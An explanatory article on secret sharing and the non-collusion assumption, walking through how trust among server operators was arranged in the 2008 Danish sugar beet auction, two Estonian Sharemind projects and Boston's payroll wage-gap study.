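# Real deployments that relied on non-colluding servers and how their trust was arranged

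## What does it mean for servers not to collude?

Some computer systems work on data that no single organisation should be able to read. A program on each contributor's device, called the client, splits each item of data into pieces and sends them to servers run by different organisations. A single piece is meaningless on its own, but together the servers can compute something useful, such as a total or an auction's clearing price. The first large practical use came in 2008, when Danish farmers and a sugar company traded production contracts this way (Talviste, 2015, *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation*). Later projects applied related methods to payroll surveys, browser statistics and pandemic monitoring.

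The arrangement fails if the operators, the organisations that run the servers and control their keys and staff, put the pieces back together. Designers therefore rely on a non-collusion assumption, which holds that the operators who combine their data, willingly or under compulsion, will be too few to recover the secret. This assumption is a judgement about institutions that cannot be proved, and it can only be as good as the reasons for trusting the particular operators.

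The question also arises for AI models. Anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, can run the model. An owner who runs a model in somebody else's data centre may want to prevent the hosts from copying the weights. One option is a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can prove to an outsider which program is running. The model's owner then has to trust the chip's maker. Another option is to split the weights between several hosts and trust them not to combine their pieces.

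### One number in two shares

Suppose a phone has to report 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". It does its arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101, so every number is between 0 and 100. The phone picks a random number in that range, say 37, and sends it to the first server. If the answer is "yes", it sends the second server 65, because 37 + 65 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1. The two numbers are called secret shares of the answer, and this way of making them is called additive sharing.

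The first operator learns nothing from 37, since the phone picked it without regard to the answer. The second operator learns nothing from 65 either, although that share depends on the answer. If r is the random number, the second share is 1 − r when the answer is 1 ("yes") and −r when it is 0 ("no"). In both cases, as r runs through its 101 possible values, the share takes every value from 0 to 100 exactly once, so 65 is as likely as any other number. The operator could have received 65 because r was 37 and the answer was "yes", or because r was 36 and the answer was "no", and the share gives no reason to favor either explanation. More computing power does not help, because the share alone contains no information about the answer.

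*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017), a design for collecting statistics from phones and browsers, uses the general version. With s servers, the client picks s random numbers, called shares, that add up to the true value modulo a prime. Anyone who has all but one of the shares learns nothing about the value. Each server can also add up its shares from many clients, so the servers can compute a total without anyone reading an individual report.

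### Thresholds

Additive sharing needs every share to recover the value. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to choose the threshold, the number of shares that suffices. Suppose the secret is again 1, and any two of three servers should be able to recover it. The client picks a line with a random slope and height 1 at x = 0, for instance 1 + 40x, and gives the servers its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 41, 81 and 20 modulo 101. Two points determine a line, so any two servers can compute its height at x = 0, which is the secret. One server alone learns nothing about the secret, because exactly one slope fits its point for each possible secret, and all slopes were equally likely. For a threshold of k, the client uses a random polynomial of degree k − 1 instead of a line.

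Shamir was thinking of how to store cryptographic keys. A single copy is easy to lose, and keeping several makes theft easier, whereas a two-of-three split survives the destruction of one share and the theft of another. Each share is no larger than the secret. The owner can also issue new shares for the same secret at any time, and a thief cannot combine an old share with a new one.

Two servers with additive shares and three servers with a threshold of two may look like weaker and stronger versions of the same protection. For privacy it is the other way round. With two servers, either operator's honesty is enough. With three, two operators must be honest, because any pair can recover the secret, and there are now three pairs to worry about instead of one. If each operator had an independent 10% chance of giving up its share, the two-server secret would leak 1% of the time and the three-server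 secret 2.8% of the time. What the third server buys is survival, since the loss of one share no longer destroys the secret. (The independence in this sum is generous. Real operators may share suppliers, staff or a government.)

The lower threshold also has a computational reason. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several servers compute a result from shares without any of them seeing the inputs. To add two values, each server just adds the shares it holds. Multiplication is harder because when each server multiplies its points on two lines, the products lie on a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Three servers are just enough, and they then need an extra exchange of messages to get back to a line. With an original threshold of three, the product would have degree four and the method would need five servers. Protocols of this kind therefore require an honest majority.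 Others tolerate the corruption of all servers but one, though they cannot in general stop a corrupt server from halting the computation before the others get their result.

### Misbehaviour inside and outside the protocol

Cryptographers classify protocols by the kind of misbehaviour they withstand. A semi-honest server follows the protocol, but its operator tries to learn what it can from everything the server receives. A malicious server may also deviate from it, for example by sending false values or leaving out some contributions. According to Talviste, the Danish auction was secure only against semi-honest servers.

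Even a protocol with stronger guarantees may protect only privacy and not the accuracy of the result. In *Prio*, privacy holds as long as one server is honest, but the total is correct only if all of them are. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard for a pair of servers that add up reports, accepts the same limitation, since either server can change the result by any amount. Anyone relying on the statistics therefore needs both operators to be honest, even though one is enough to protect users' privacy.

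Collusion differs from both kinds of misbehaviour because it can happen entirely outside the protocol. Both servers could run faultlessly for a year, and then the first operator could send a copy of its file of shares to the second, who adds the phone's two shares, 37 and 65. The protocol messages would be unchanged and the published totals correct, so the phone would have nothing to detect. A proof of security against one malicious server doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the attacker controls only one server, and here the second operator holds the shares from both.

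This can also happen without either operator intending it. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that the two servers can share unencrypted data "purposefully or accidentally". An attacker who breaks into both servers, or a court that orders both operators to hand over their files, gets the same two numbers.

Mirja Kühlewind, Tommy Pauly and Christopher Wood conclude in *Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy* (RFC Editor, 2024) that technical measures in a protocol cannot currently guarantee that two parties are not colluding. They mainly suggest contracts that forbid logging or sharing data, and audits to check compliance. They also suggest dividing the data among more parties, but note that this can increase the number of parties that users have to trust. Adding a third server improves privacy if all three shares are needed to reconstruct the data, but weakens it if any two are enough.

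Some cryptographers have tried to make collusion at least risky. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2021), imagine a buyer who offers servers $100 each for a disguised version of their shares. Under ordinary secret sharing, the owner knows every share and could have made the disguised version too, so it proves nothing in court. Their scheme puts into each share a part that the owner never learns, so the owner cannot fabricate the evidence. But the owner still has to obtain what the servers handed over and the buyer's program for reassembling the secret. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a special investigator with private keys, but its tracing also starts from a program that the colluders have built. If two operators simply email each other a file, there is no such program to trace.

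Gong, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, avoid that requirement with financial incentives. In their simpler mechanism, the first party to prove that it knows something about the secret gets a reward and all the others pay a penalty, so each colluder has a reason to betray the rest. With a threshold of two, this deters collusion only if no operator is malicious, meaning willing to lose money to do harm. With three servers, it can also punish an innocent one. If two collude and one of them reports it, the third pays a penalty along with the other colluder. Such penalties seem a reasonable way to deter operators who would collude for profit, but they would do little to prevent theft of the shares or a court order to hand them over.

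### Five roles

The number of parties that could each recover the data alone depends on how five roles are divided among organisations. One organisation may hold several or all of these roles, so a diagram naming two or three companies does not show that number.

- The operator can read whatever reaches its server. In 2011 an Estonian trade association collected its members' financial figures through servers at three separate companies, but for lack of resources one person administered all three. Talviste points out that this administrator could have recombined the original figures. Three companies appeared on the diagram, and one person was enough.

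- The software author writes the program that the servers run. If every operator installs the same author's updates without checking them, the author can reach every share. Publishing the code helps only to the extent that somebody reads it.

- The hardware host owns the machines, and is often a cloud company. Energiauktion.dk, a Danish electricity auction, placed its computing servers in Amazon's cloud. A host in that position may be able to read the memory of all the servers unless something such as a TEE prevents it.

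- The supplier of the client controls the moment before the split. In the Danish sugar auction, a program in the bidder's web browser divided each bid and encrypted the shares with keys that came bundled with it. A dishonest supplier could have bundled its own keys. *Synopsis* (2025), a system for finding trends in messages that people donate, is frank about a related problem. One organisation controls all the code, and if its subsidiaries worked together they could change the code to regain access to future messages. The designers chose protection against malicious servers anyway, mainly because it gives some party a signal when something goes wrong.

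- The recipient of the result, which the draft standard calls the collector, normally sees only totals. It may also run one of the servers, as Geoghegan and colleagues explicitly allow.

### What the result gives away

Keeping the shares apart hides the inputs, but the recipient may still be able to infer them from the result, even if every server is honest. If two people compute the average of their salaries, each can double it and subtract their own salary to find the other's, however good the protocol is. A larger group is safer only if its members are real. Geoghegan and colleagues describe a recipient who submits reports with known contents and subtracts them from the total, leaving the combined answers of the few genuine contributors. A minimum group size does not stop this if the fake reports count towards it.

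The usual remedy is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much including or excluding one person's data can change the probability of any published result. Systems meet the limit by adding random noise. NIST, the US standards institute, explained in 2025 that this noise should obscure individuals while leaving the statistics useful. *Prio* does not add noise itself, so its operators have to arrange for it separately. If two servers are each responsible for independently adding enough noise to meet the limit, the protection holds even if one of them adds none.

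### Reasons for expecting operators to keep apart

Any two-server system that splits data in this way must assume that the servers don't collude. *Silent Guardians* (2026), a design for running decision trees on private data, calls this assumption inherent, since one share must reveal nothing and both together must reveal everything. Designers can, however, choose operators that have reasons not to collude. *P²RAG* (2026), a two-server design for retrieving documents to help answer a user's prompt, repeats a list of such reasons that Microsoft researchers gave in 2011. Collusion may be physically infeasible, too expensive, illegal or contrary to the parties' business interests. If separate attackers break into the two servers, they may be unable to coordinate.

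*Pura* (2025), a design for private face recognition, treats collusion as unrealistic when competing cloud companies run the two servers, because a company that hands over its data also gives its rival evidence of wrongdoing. This gives the companies some reason not to collude, but a rival that asked for the data would incriminate itself by revealing the evidence. Competition for customers also does not restrain an employee with access to both servers, or a supplier of software to both companies. The argument is stronger when the operators have their own interests to protect in the secret, so that a company would give up its bargaining position by giving away its share.

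## Why did the Danish and Estonian projects give servers to parties with opposing interests?

The Danish sugar beet auction of January 2008 is the best-known case in which the server operators had their own interests to protect. Several thousand Danish farmers grew beets for Danisco, the only company in the country that processed them. Each farmer had a contract that gave them the right and the obligation to deliver a certain amount. Farmers sold these contracts to one another through printed advertisements and personal connections, according to *Using Market Design and Cryptography to Enable New Business*, a set of slides by Pagter, a member of the project. Then the European Union cut its support for beet growing, and one of Denmark's three sugar factories closed. Many growers near it wanted to sell their contracts, and the industry needed a national market.

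### The search for an auctioneer

The project's economists proposed a double auction, in which buyers and sellers bid at the same time. Each bidder states, for every possible price, how much they would buy or sell. In a sample bid printed in the research magazine ERCIM News, a farmer offers to buy 100 tons if the price is 700 kroner or lower, and 300 tons if it is 400 or lower. The auctioneer adds up demand and supply at each price. Demand falls and supply grows as the price rises, and the price where they meet is called the market clearing price. Everybody then trades the quantity they named for that price.

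A bid therefore contains much more than the auction needs to publish. If the price came out at 600 kroner, the farmer in the example would buy 100 tons, but the auctioneer would also know about the 300 tons at 400. From a full set of bids, Danisco could have estimated how profitable each farm was while it was renegotiating contracts and pricing with the farmers. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, who built the system, argues that fear of this could have changed how farmers bid, even if Danisco never misused the information. That would have spoiled the auction, which works best when farmers bid what the contracts are worth to them.

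Even without names, the bids would reveal the industry's whole demand curve, which a monopolist could use, for example, when setting the price of extra processing capacity. The team considered a more efficient method from electronic voting, in which one party shuffles the encrypted bids and a second party decrypts them without knowing whose they are, but the second party would still see the demand curve.

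Danisco would not let DKS, the growers' association, run the auction alone. Danisco administered the quantities in the contracts, and some farmers' contracts served as security for their debts to the company. Its objection concerned control over its collateral more than secrecy.

A consultancy could have acted as a neutral auctioneer, but it would have been very expensive. Danisco and DKS would also still have had to agree on whether its security rules were good enough, including who could see the bids and who was liable for a leak. The team thought that such negotiations might have stopped the project altogether. (The comparison of costs flatters the cryptography, because the researchers worked for free. They concede this, but reply that the same system can serve many auctions. This one did run every year until 2015, as Antonsen reports in *From theory to reality*, an account published by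 Partisia, a company that one of the researchers co-founded.)

### Three laptops and three USB sticks

The Danish project divided the auctioneer's job among three operators. Danisco and DKS each ran one server, and SIMAP, a publicly funded research project, ran the third. SIMAP's cryptographers and economists had designed the system and written its software. The servers used Shamir's secret sharing with a threshold of two, so any two operators could together recover every bid.

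Bogetoft and colleagues settled for semi-honest security because none of the three parties running the servers seriously suspected the others of planning an active attack, and none wanted responsibility for storing the farmers' data. The researchers say the arrangement lets a party "choose not to know".

Any two of the servers could have combined their keys to read a farmer's bid. A bid was a list of 4,000 numbers, one for each possible price, and sending three encrypted shares of each number would have tripled its size. Instead, a program in the farmer's browser hid each number by adding three random-looking masks to it. The program then encrypted the keys that generated the masks so that each server could compute two of the three masks, and any two servers together could compute all three.

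Suppose, working modulo 101 as before, that a farmer wants 20 tons and the masks are 30, 45 and 60. The program sends 54, the remainder of 155. The first server has the masks 45 and 60, and subtracting them leaves 50. This is the farmer's quantity plus the mask the server lacks, so the quantity could be anything. But the second server has that mask, 30, so the two operators could recover the 20 tons by sharing what they have. Operators who followed the protocol would instead convert what they had into ordinary Shamir shares and compute with those.

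A database stored the encrypted bids until bidding closed. The computation ran on 14 January 2008 on three Dell laptops connected by a local network. Each organisation's representative plugged a USB stick containing the private keys into their own machine and unlocked it with a password. To find the clearing price, the servers compared total demand with total supply at the middle price, then at the middle of the remaining half, and so on. About 12 comparisons were enough for 4,000 prices. The servers could safely reveal the result of each comparison, because anyone who knows the clearing price can work out that demand was higher than supply below it and lower above it.

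The 1,229 farmers who took part could each bid to buy, sell or both. Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) reports some 2,400 bids, containing about nine million individual numbers. The computation took about half an hour, most of it spent decrypting shares. Production rights for around 25,000 tons changed hands. Besides the price, the servers revealed how much each bidder would buy or sell at that price, and they could open a few further bids if supply and demand didn't match exactly.

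After the farmers had bid, an online survey asked them whether it was important to keep their bids confidential. Of the respondents, 35% agreed strongly, 43% agreed, 18% didn't know and 3% disagreed. Antonsen adds that 86% were satisfied with the confidentiality they got. This is decent evidence that farmers cared about secrecy, but we can learn little from it about the system, since the researchers say that most farmers would have had no idea what multi-party computation is. Some may have been reassured just because their own association ran one of the servers.

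### What opposing interests can explain

The argument from opposing interests has to work separately for each of the three pairs of operators. It works well for Danisco and DKS, because Danisco stood to gain from seeing the bids and DKS represented the people who would lose if it did. But Danisco had no obvious reason to refuse if somebody offered to show it the bids, so the protection depended entirely on DKS refusing to collude.

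The argument from opposing interests doesn't cover Danisco and the researchers, who together could have recovered every bid without DKS noticing. The researchers had no stake in the price of beets, and they needed Danisco's cooperation for their experiment. Nothing suggests that they misused their position, but they had no conflict of interest with Danisco to prevent it. They had also written the software, which gave them another possible way to get the bids. Collusion between DKS and the researchers mattered less to Danisco, because the bids were the farmers' secret and not its own.

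Concern for their reputation probably restrained the researchers. *Secure Computing, Economy, and Trust* (Bogetoft, Damgård and colleagues, 2005), written by much of the same team, makes a similar argument about operators, which it expects to be large organisations or public institutions that would suffer badly if anyone found them obstructing an auction. But that argument concerns servers that break the protocol, in a version of the system that could detect this. The 2008 auction had no such detection. If the researchers had been caught passing farmers' bids to Danisco, they would have ruined the first large demonstration of their own technology. This is a good reason to trust them, but its strength depends on how likely they were to be caught, and it differs from the opposing interests that kept Danisco and DKS from colluding.

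Other researchers had suggested splitting trust between an auctioneer and the seller. The 2005 report also warns that in some auctions both can profit from cheating the buyer, so splitting the data between them would not protect the buyer. For instance, if the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who can read the bids can help the seller add a false bid just below the highest.

Danisco and DKS could in principle have managed without the researchers by using two servers and requiring both shares. The team knew of protocols that need only one honest operator, but protecting these against active cheating was inefficient. Three servers allowed much more efficient methods, and the team also considered a three-party arrangement natural in the circumstances. However, it meant that farmers had to trust an extra organisation. The economist Peter Bogetoft, a project member, told Copenhagen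 Business School that each party need trust only some of the participants, "possibly only themselves". That is true of the technology in general, but not of the system that ran in January 2008, in which a farmer who trusted DKS completely still needed either Danisco or the researchers to be honest as well.

This matters less if the main purpose was to relieve everyone of responsibility for the data. Decision-makers at Danisco and DKS said in an interview that the security policy was easy to explain to farmers because there were no readable bids. *Efficient and Confidential Reallocation of Contracts* (Bogetoft and Nielsen, 2012) likewise presents conflicting interests as the obstacle to cooperation that the technology overcame. On this view, the industry wanted split servers because of the conflict. But for two of the three pairs of servers, the conflict mostly wasn't what kept them from colluding.

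### Competitors as hosts

A few years later in Estonia, ITL, an association of information technology and telecommunications companies, wanted its members to be able to compare themselves with the best in the sector. The government published company figures only once a year, when they were already about six months old. ITL decided to collect turnover, staff numbers, export share and added value twice a year, and labour costs, training costs and profit once a year. Under its first plan, all the data would have gone to ITL's board, which consisted of the heads of competing companies.

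*Deploying secure multiparty computation for joint data analysis* (Talviste, 2011), a thesis by one of the system's developers, describes the alternative that the board accepted, which used Sharemind, a multi-party computation system from the Estonian company Cybernetica. A member's browser split each figure into three additive shares and sent one each to servers hosted by Cybernetica and two other ITL members, Microlink and Zone Media. Rebuilding a stored figure took all three shares, but during the computation the protocols guaranteed secrecy only if no more than one server was corrupted, and only against semi-honest behaviour.

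ITL invited 29 companies in February 2011, and by the first deadline only seven had filled in the form for the whole of 2010. After two extensions there were 17 full-year forms with six figures each (ITL left out profit because of the economic crisis) and 12 half-year forms with four, so the servers handled at most 150 figures. The servers sorted each indicator separately, so a company's turnover no longer stood next to its labour costs, and the board received the sorted lists of real values without names. In a list of 17 turnovers, a board member who knew the industry could probably guess whose was the largest.

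ITL's members didn't demand much before agreeing. The association asked for the form to be part of its existing website, and members received an explanation of the security measures. Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson surveyed 12 participants in *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis*. Seven said they had submitted their data because of the security measures, and five said they would have submitted it anyway. The stakes were limited because all the indicators would become public about half a year later. The figures also described companies, not individuals, and the published accounts of the project mention no decision by the data protection authority.

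Bogdanov and colleagues argue that the three hosts, who were competitors, would not collude because their own data was in the system and they wanted to keep it private. This argument is weaker for other companies' data. Each record carried the company's identity in readable form, so hosts who colluded could have rebuilt their rivals' figures and left their own alone. Their only reason to protect those figures was a general interest in keeping the project alive. At least 14 of the 17 companies that filled in the full-year form were not hosts.

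In practice the hosts' rivalry did little to protect the data. The hosts were providing servers for free and wanted to do little work, so they let the single administrator mentioned earlier set up all three servers and run the computations. Getting all the shares would therefore not have required persuading a competitor to hand over its own. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and say that in future each host should maintain its own server. ITL used the system twice in 2011. After that, Talviste reports, its board no longer felt a need for the extra privacy and switched to a more open way of collecting the figures.

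### Tax records and two public bodies

The second Estonian project used far more sensitive data and arranged its servers much more carefully. It also began with ITL, which wanted to know why 43% of students who enrolled in information technology courses between 2006 and 2012 had quit by the end of that period. One theory was that companies were hiring them before they graduated. Statisticians at the Estonian Center for Applied Research could test this by linking education records with tax records, but data protection and tax secrecy laws were an obstacle.

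The tax authority usually released incomes only for groups of at least three similar people and dropped anyone in a smaller group. The statisticians tried this in parallel and lost between 10% and 30% of their sample. When they applied a similar rule to the tax data as well, they lost between 84% and 97%. With multi-party computation, the statisticians could use everyone's records without seeing them.

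The Estonian Information System Authority, the Ministry of Finance's IT centre and Cybernetica each ran one of the three Sharemind servers in its own data centre (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016, *Students and Taxes*). The Ministry of Education and the Tax and Customs Board split their records into shares before the data left their premises. In March 2015 they uploaded 623,361 education records and 10,495,760 tax records. Preparing these for analysis took about 385 hours of computation.

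Getting permission took longer because the Tax and Customs Board first wanted the project to apply to Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate. The team sent the Inspectorate a description of every data field, an explanation of secret sharing and a map of who would do what, then had to explain it all again at a meeting. In January 2014 the Inspectorate replied that the study as described did not process personal data and so needed no permission.

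This decision was narrow in scope. Legal researchers at the University of Göttingen later reached the same conclusion about this study under the EU rules of the time, but they declined to generalise because such a system can also be programmed to publish an individual's record. The decision therefore depended on the outputs being statistical summaries, and presumably also on the hosts keeping their shares apart, since the combined shares would plainly be personal data. It did not cover the readable list of student IDs that the Ministry of Education sent the tax authority to avoid uploading the whole population's tax records. Sending that list required a separate contract under the ordinary data protection rules.

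The Ministry of Finance's IT centre, which processes tax data for the tax authority, then asked for the complete source code. Its staff reviewed the code and installed the system internally to see what an analyst could learn from it. They found the software well made but lacked the expertise to check the cryptography, which they trusted because other researchers had reviewed it. The centre compiled the first version itself, but Cybernetica later supplied the compiled programs to everyone.

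The three hosts also signed a contract with the Ministry of Education in December 2014, promising to compute only the permitted functions, not to collude or reveal personal data, and to delete their shares on an agreed date. According to *Sharemind*, a presentation by Cybernetica employee Siim, the tax authority's internal oversight department agreed to upload real records the following month.

The three Estonian hosts had no obvious opposing interests. Two were public bodies, and the third, Cybernetica, had developed the software. The Ministry of Finance's IT centre already had lawful access to the tax data, so collusion would have gained it only the education records. A government determined to link the two databases would have had little need for the hosts' help, since its own agencies held both. The arrangement mainly protected the records from the statisticians, Cybernetica and any single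 agency acting alone.

The IT centre's server gave the tax side a veto, because Sharemind runs a computation only if all three hosts take part. The centre could stop the study by switching off its machine. This veto is a more concrete safeguard than a supposed conflict of interest, but it protects only against misuse through the system itself. It does not let a host take back shares that the others have already copied.

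The hosts did at least run their servers separately. The statisticians' connection often broke during long computations, and the servers had to restart about 25 times. Each restart could take up to a full working day because it involved staff at three organisations. These delays are the best evidence that nobody had the kind of access to all three machines that ITL's administrator had.

The statisticians could ask only the questions in an agreed study plan. The software could also have added noise to the results for differential privacy, but the team left this off to show how accurate the method could be. The main finding went against the theory, at least for bachelor's students, since those in information technology worked no more than those in other subjects.

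Mistakes were harder to notice because nobody could look at the data. An analyst assigned the wrong codes to students' status (graduated, quit or still enrolled), and the resulting charts looked plausible enough that nobody noticed until very late. There was not enough time to run everything again before the hosts deleted their shares on 1 July 2015, as the contract required, so the statisticians had to leave some of the charts out of their report.

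## How did the Boston wage-gap study persuade employers to submit payroll data?

Unlike the Estonian study, which needed permission to combine records the state already held, Boston's wage-gap study needed payroll data from private employers, who could decline to provide it. At first, its organizers also couldn't find anyone willing to receive the data.

In 2013 Mayor Thomas Menino set out to close the city's gender wage gap. Employers signed a pledge, the 100% Talent Compact, promising among other things to contribute data to a report that would not identify any of them. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and local employers, ran the project. Chief executives signed, but their lawyers and personnel departments refused to release the data, according to *gender pay equity*, an article in Boston University's magazine, Bostonia. Boston University's *Computational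 Thinking Breaks a Logjam* (2015) explains that payroll figures could help competitors, embarrass the company or give employees evidence for a lawsuit. Leaving out company names would not have helped much because, as the university's researchers point out in Future of Privacy Forum's *DE-ID 201 Webinar Meeting Notes* (2018), anyone can look up how many people a listed company employs and what it spends on salaries.

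*User-centric Distributed Solutions for Privacy-preserving Analytics* (Bestavros, Lapets and Varia, 2017) reports that no single institution would accept liability for a leak, including the major local university that the Council had enlisted to do the study. Some 200 companies and their employees might have sued after a successful hack. The Council spent more than a year looking for a confidential method. In 2014 a former adviser to Menino introduced it to Azer Bestavros, a computer scientist at Boston University (BU), who proposed that BU do the work without ever being able to read the data, which would greatly reduce BU's potential liability.

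### Masks and totals

*Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes the protocol. Suppose two employers want to know how much they pay women in total. Employer A pays $20 million and employer B pays $30 million. The real software worked modulo 2⁶⁴, but this example uses modulo 101.

1. The Council's browser creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a private key, which alone can decrypt. The Council keeps the private key, sends the public key to BU's server and emails the employers an identifier for the session.
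2. Employer A's browser picks a random mask, say 90, and adds it to 20. The sum is 110, which leaves a remainder of 9. The browser sends the 9 to BU's server, along with the mask encrypted under the Council's public key. Employer B's browser picks 45 and sends 75 and its own encrypted mask.
3. BU's server adds the masked figures, 9 and 75, and gets 84.
4. The Council downloads the 84 and the encrypted masks. Its browser decrypts the masks and adds them up, which gives 135, or 34 after taking the remainder. Subtracting 34 from 84 leaves 50, so the two employers pay women $50 million.

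The software did this for every cell of a table that broke pay down by sex, ethnicity and type of job. Employers entered only their own totals, so no individual's salary left the company, even in masked form. The server withheld the combined totals until at least five employers had submitted data, because a total over very few employers would reveal their figures.

A mask and a masked figure are two additive shares. BU has employer A's masked figure, 9, and the Council has the mask, 90. Anyone with both can work out the original figure, 20. To collude, BU could send the Council the individual masked figures, or the Council could give BU its private key.

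Unlike an operator in ordinary additive sharing, BU received both shares, one of them encrypted, so it had all the information and lacked only the key. The 2016 software used 1,024-bit RSA keys, which were already shorter than US standards recommended, so a copy of BU's database might not stay unreadable for decades.

On the other hand, the Council can protect old data simply by destroying its private key once it has the result. After that, even a court order to both organisations would produce nothing readable, provided nobody has kept the decrypted masks. Lapets and colleagues leave the key's destruction to the Council, if the parties have agreed to it. BU could also have kept only a running total and discarded each masked figure on arrival, but then an employer could not have replaced a mistaken entry.

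All this assumes semi-honest parties. BU's server delivered both the web page and the Council's public key to the employers, so a malicious BU could have substituted its own key, read the masks and encrypted them again for the Council, all without the Council's help. A malicious Council might also have been able to isolate one employer's figures without BU's help, by sending that employer the identifier of a separate session and making up the other four entries.

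### Why BU and the Council were supposed to keep apart

The researchers considered semi-honest security sufficient because neither organisation had a clear reason to cheat. Both wanted the study to succeed, and BU depended on its reputation as a research institution. Above all, anyone who obtained an employer's figures would also take on the liability that had stalled the project.

The argument that operators would rather not have the data is stronger in Boston, where institutions had already turned it down, than in the many designs that just assert it. But an institution's reluctance gives little assurance about what a curious employee might do, or about a lawyer for underpaid workers who asks a court for the records.

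This reasoning also differs from that in the Danish auction, because BU and the Council wanted the same thing, while the sugar company and the growers' association wanted opposite things. By the time the first wage report came out, the Council had moved into the Hariri Institute, the BU research centre that ran the server, according to Boston University's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. Sharing a building does not give BU the private key, but an employer relying on the two organisations' independence would have had reason to ask who looked after the Council's computers.

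### One server and a browser

The masks go through BU's server because the Council had no server of its own. The researchers first built a prototype on Viff, an open-source program for multi-party computation, with two servers at separate organisations. Both servers had to stay online throughout the computation, and the Council lacked the expertise to set one up. BU could have run the second server for the Council, but the researchers rejected this because it would have placed too much trust in BU.

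In the final design, the Council has to be online only twice, to start the session and to fetch the result. Employers can submit at any time during a session, which lasts two weeks on average. Only BU's server has to stay on. It ran in Amazon's cloud, which was less of a concern than it would have been in other designs because the data stored there was either masked or encrypted.

The researchers also considered the textbook method for adding secret numbers, in which one participant adds a random number to its own figure, the others add theirs in turn, and the first then subtracts the random number. This would have required dozens of companies to coordinate, and a single typing mistake would have forced them all to start again. Sharemind, the Estonian system, needed three operators and was closed-source, so outsiders could not audit it. A hosted version existed, but its three operators, Cybernetica,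 Partisia and the Alexandra Institute, had their servers outside the United States. American employers might not have known what legal remedy they had if the operators colluded.

### Lawyers, executives and spreadsheets

The protocol also had to be simple enough for lawyers and executives to understand and approve, according to the requirements listed in *Web-based Multi-Party Computation with Application to Anonymous Aggregate Compensation Analytics* (Bestavros, 2016). The researchers spent nearly two years in discussions with lawyers, technology chiefs, personnel managers and city officials, using whiteboards and slides to explain secret sharing. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), a case study based partly on interviews with people from BU and the Council, concludes that this work took more resources than the computing did, and considers the ease of explaining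 the protocol a major reason business leaders trusted it.

The explanations did not convince every employer, and some still insisted that BU and the Council sign a non-disclosure agreement, although the masked data meant nothing by itself. Lapets and colleagues thought a "non-collusion agreement" with enforceable civil penalties would have served these employers better. The two agreements may differ less than they suggest, because a promise by BU not to disclose an employer's masked figures to anyone would also bar it from giving them to the Council. Whether these agreements went that far depends on their wording.

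The software gave staff a spreadsheet-like form where they could type or paste in their figures, and it warned them about suspicious entries before they submitted. These warnings mattered because one wrong figure would spoil the total, and nobody could check the entries afterwards to find it. In 2018 BU adapted the software for a survey of how much nine companies spent with minority-owned businesses. One participant got an error because the software didn't accept numbers above about 4.3 billion.

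Secrecy probably mattered more to the lawyers than to some of the people entering the data. Bestavros's slides about the first collection day, 8 June 2015, quote someone telling a Council employee that if the system failed, "I will just fax you the spreadsheet".

### Who took part

About 40 employers took part in the first session, a pilot. The first published report used data from the 2016 session, which covered 69 employers and 112,600 employees, or 11% of the area's workforce. Women in that session's data earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* (2018) that 114 employers submitted data on 166,705 employees in 2017, about 16% of the workforce. For every dollar white men earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and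 Hispanic women 49.

The 2023 session covered 17% of the workforce. The gender gap in base pay had fallen to 21 cents on the dollar, from 30 cents two years earlier, but was 30 cents with performance pay included, according to Wojtanik's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline*. By 2025 the gap had fallen to 12 cents, or 18 with performance pay, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). The racial gap in base pay widened from 27 to 31 cents over the same two years.

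The 2025 figures came from 101 organisations with 125,000 employees, only 11% of the workforce, so some of the apparent progress may reflect a change in who took part. With only totals, analysts cannot compare just the employers that submitted data both times. Neha Gondal, the BU sociologist who worked on the analysis, pointed to more women in senior jobs and to a fall in men's pay, which the data could not explain.

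The Council's directors have repeatedly said that the cryptography persuaded employers, and the project had been stuck before BU offered it. Masking the data removed an objection that had stopped everyone. It may also have helped that five of the Council's main sponsors, including the bank State Street, tried the system before dozens of other employers did, and that participants can see how they rank against the others. Even so, not every employer had a reason to take part, and many signers didn't submit data in a given round as they had promised. The Council had 110 signers in March 2016 and more than 250 by the 2023 round, and well under half of them seem to have submitted data in 2025.

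### When reporting became compulsory

In July 2024 Massachusetts passed a law requiring employers with at least 100 employees there to file workforce data, and the state chose Boston University (BU) to build the platform. The university's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* describes the technology as if companies would mask their figures before submitting them, as they do in the Boston study.

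The state's documents describe a different process. Employers upload a PDF or image of a form they already send to the federal government, according to the *Workforce Data Reporting FAQs* of the state's labour office. The form gives the number of employees by sex, race and type of job. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 32* (2024), part of the new law, requires the Secretary of State to accept the forms by the "least restrictive means available", including email and paper, and to pass them to the labour office. The law also exempts the forms from public-records requests.

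BU's researchers then received the readable forms. For the labour office's *2025 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report*, they processed 3,014 forms from private and nonprofit employers, covering more than 816,000 employees. They kept the files in a room with restricted access, on computers never connected to the internet. Software extracted the numbers, and the researchers corrected large errors by hand. They used multi-party computation only for the analysis, then added noise to the results.

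The team configured this software on its own computers, so BU apparently ran all the servers. If so, the non-collusion assumption did little to protect employers from BU, whose researchers had already handled the original forms. Splitting the data may still have limited what an intruder could learn from a single machine.

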